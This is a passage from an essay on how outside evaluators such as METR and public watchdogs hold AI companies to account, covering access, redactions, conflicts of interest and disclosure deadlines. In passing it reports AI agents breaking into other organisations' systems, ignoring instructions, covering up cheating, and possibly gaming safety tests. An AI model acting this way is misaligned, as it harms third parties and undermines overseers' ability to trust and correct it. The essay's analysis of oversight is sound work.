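| Pilot at OpenAI with Redwood Research, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Redact sensitive information; METR could not disclose the redactions | Most of the detail in a 61-page report |
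| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks, and about 15 interviews | Redact any non-public information; METR could say so | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
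| Staff working inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | Narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly; no veto | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a fairly good test of the argument for private pressure, because Anthropic had almost complete control over it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes write that Anthropic could have blocked publication but redacted nothing, and that its comments led to minor changes but altered none of their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

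That verdict was easy for Anthropic to publish, because a company can quote the agreement about risk and leave out the doubts about method. The lack of redactions is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic would have allowed a damaging verdict to be published.

METR's November work was less comfortable for Anthropic. METR had much more access and examined a different danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic let METR publish this while preparing to sell shares to the public.

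The same investigation supports the claim that confidential detail improves criticism. METR's view of what might slow the research down changed several times as it received more detail, so public documents had not been enough. But more access also gave Anthropic more to redact. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and could respond to redactions only by disclosing them and saying whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

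METR could share its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, but the public can't check much of the reasoning behind it. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data, and quotes METR's complaint that people have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

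Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly on safety grounds. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing what drives the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a serious reason for secrecy, though it doesn't apply to a missing system card or a broken promise. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same details are commercially valuable and outsiders can't tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or commercial reasons.

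Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had described the harm of such secrecy six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that an auditor needs an agreed standard, and that nobody has one for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that the company's training taught its models to game them. If evaluators base their conclusions on evidence nobody else can see, other researchers can't find their mistakes or develop better methods.

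One compromise is to show the full evidence to another party that can keep it confidential. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the evidence from Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. A second evaluator could also read the unredacted report and say whether it supports METR's conclusions, so that the public would not have to rely on METR's word alone.

### Does criticism cost access?

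METR has published unfavourable findings and kept its access. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Five months later, six METR staff had company laptops and desks at Anthropic.

Companies can influence an evaluator without ending its access. After investigating the attack on Hugging Face, METR admitted that it had softened some choices of wording and redaction for fear of discouraging future invitations. Anthropic's newer arrangements could create a similar pressure. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three levels of access, and only evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, at that level,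 was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving the group more access afterwards. SecureBio may still write exactly what it thinks, but the prospect of more access could give it a reason to soften its review.

Publicity may even have helped METR get better terms. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and METR set out its own conditions the day before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks, so the company may already have been changing its position.

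There is decent evidence that private access leads to repairs, such as the patches OpenAI says it made after METR and Redwood's pilot. At Anthropic, just preparing to share records helped. The company had searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. While assembling files for METR in August, its staff noticed that the search had missed a set of records, which included a fourth break-in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the fourth case and reported that a wider search of roughly 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

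These successes make private pressure look more reliable than it is, because outsiders rarely hear about private criticism that a company ignored, while anyone can see when a watchdog's public warnings fail.

The OpenAI pilot also shows the downside of silence. It ended on 11 August, but the public did not hear about the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring until 22 October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In the ten weeks between, OpenAI told the public how much it had extended its monitoring, and it released GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators had examined the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings may not have applied to the newer version. But people deciding whether to trust OpenAI's monitoring had only the company's account of it.

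A company can also gain credit just by letting an evaluator in. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and named METR as an example. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR has about 35 employees and only as much authority as Anthropic allows. METR has had to explain in the past that it was not auditing companies. In its own rules, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" outside review, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, could have requested a review of the August risk report but had not done so when Mowshowitz (2026) wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*.

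Private pressure therefore seems better for finding and fixing faults inside a company, provided that the evaluator can publish its conclusions and say what the company removed. It is a poor way to challenge a decision that executives made deliberately, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. A watchdog without access gives up most of its influence if it stays quiet.

### What critics can lose

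A critic's reputation matters because most people can't check a technical accusation themselves. The quickest way to damage that reputation is to publish an accusation that proves wrong. In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking a 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, before it reached the third, ASL-3. Opus 4 was Anthropic's first model at ASL-3, and Obsolete reported that ASL-4 still had no public definition.

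Anthropic told the journalist before publication that the 2023 policy was out of date. After publication, it added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require ASL-4. Obsolete published this response and narrowed its charge to the policy's lack of the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had also promised. Obsolete also corrected a second point, because Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its website. The damage to Obsolete's credibility was probably slight, because it made the correction openly, part of its charge survived, and its error was much smaller than Greenpeace's over the Brent Spar.

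A warning about the future can damage a critic's credibility even if it wasn't wrong. The pause that the 2023 open letter asked for never took place and no catastrophe followed, which makes the next alarm easier to dismiss. But a critic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent a year should still expect three quiet years, because the chance of that is 0.95³, or about 86 percent. Someone who began by giving equal odds to this critic and to a sceptic who sees no risk should now put the chance that the critic is right at about 46 percent, down from 50.

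That defence works only for critics who gave a probability or said what they expected to see. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* complains of "breathless" accounts of AI agents, followed by debunkings that blame bad programming or poor security. It calls on critics to examine the actual routes to disaster. The article doubts that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition, but accepts that they ignored instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. A critic who had predicted those actions, without making claims about the agents' intentions, would have little to retract.

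Watchdogs and evaluators both face suspicion about their funding. OpenAI suspected its critics of working for Elon Musk. Gyges suspects METR of depending on people with ties to Anthropic, because METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges thinks the money was probably meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

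Given such ties, one would expect METR to go easy on Anthropic. Its finding about the early-warning threshold is some evidence against that, but it isn't conclusive, since a lenient evaluator would still publish a few unwelcome findings to look credible. Publishing donors' names and the amounts they give lets readers judge for themselves. Publishing the evidence works better, because it then matters less who paid for it, but heavy redaction keeps that evidence from readers.

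Friendships can be a harder problem than donations. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that accountants with similar ties would have to step aside. METR has a reasonable excuse, since few people understand frontier models well and many of them live near one another and have worked together. But it could still keep staff with close ties to a company off its reviews of that company. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to look for conflicts and publish what it finds. The expense would be small relative to the doubts this might settle.

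Safety groups also disagree about how harshly to speak. Moderates fear that an angry statement will make all of them look unreasonable, while more radical critics think politeness helps the companies. Anthropic received both kinds of criticism within about a month in autumn 2026. Nathan Calvin listed specific complaints about its conduct, and Amodei answered at length, adding that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories disagreed about much else, called the company unsafe but made no specific demands.

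Calvin wasn't gentle either. His complaints may have got an answer because they were precise enough to answer, though he also had a reputation for careful work. Groups that differ over tone can limit the harm by agreeing on the facts first. A dispute among critics about wording matters little to a company, but the company gains a lot if one critic says publicly that another has misread a document.

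### Private notice with a deadline

Security researchers routinely combine private and public pressure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days. The vendor can repair the flaw before criminals learn of it, but can't keep it secret indefinitely. Studies of software disclosure give some support to allowing vendors time for repairs.

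A watchdog could handle an apparently broken safety promise in much the same way. It would first save copies of the documents, in case the company edits them. It would then send the company the clause, the evidence, one or two precise questions and the date it plans to publish. On that date it would publish whether or not the company had replied, and print any reply in full or link to it. If the company had fixed the problem by then, the watchdog would say so.

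METR has come close to this with Anthropic. It reviewed the 11 February 2026 version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and received a revised version on 3 March. Later that month METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, with an appendix on how they differed. METR (2026) did the same in May with its review of the February risk report. Publishing both versions also lets readers see what the company wrote before it heard the complaint and what it changed afterwards, which is hard to see in nearly every case of outside criticism.

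The routine suits faults that a company can correct and that will still matter in a few weeks, such as a vague clause, a late model card or a way around a model's safeguards. A company should be able to answer a question about a document within a week or two, but it may need much longer to repair a flaw in a monitoring system. Giving Anthropic notice would probably have improved Obsolete's article, since the company's fuller answer came only after publication.

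Giving a company private notice before a public warning makes less sense when there is no specific flaw to fix. If a group objects to Anthropic racing at all, a private letter won't make Anthropic stop within 90 days. Notice can also be dangerous. If AI agents are attacking another organisation, the victim and the authorities need to know at once. A company that learns of a coming accusation may also start looking for the employee who supplied the evidence.

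Giving a company notice before warning the public works worst when a release is only days away. If a watchdog gives fourteen days' notice about a model due out in three, its warning will appear eleven days after the release. The watchdog could give one day's notice and limit its claims to what the documents prove. But a watchdog that relies on system cards can seldom do even that, because developers usually publish the card with the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and its card together, so the Midas Project could not have used the card to object beforehand. The delay mattered little in that case because the complaint was about OpenAI's continuing use of the model inside the company. When releasing a model at all would be dangerous, usually only employees and evaluators with early access could give notice in time, and evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level would need the company's permission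 to make their warning public.
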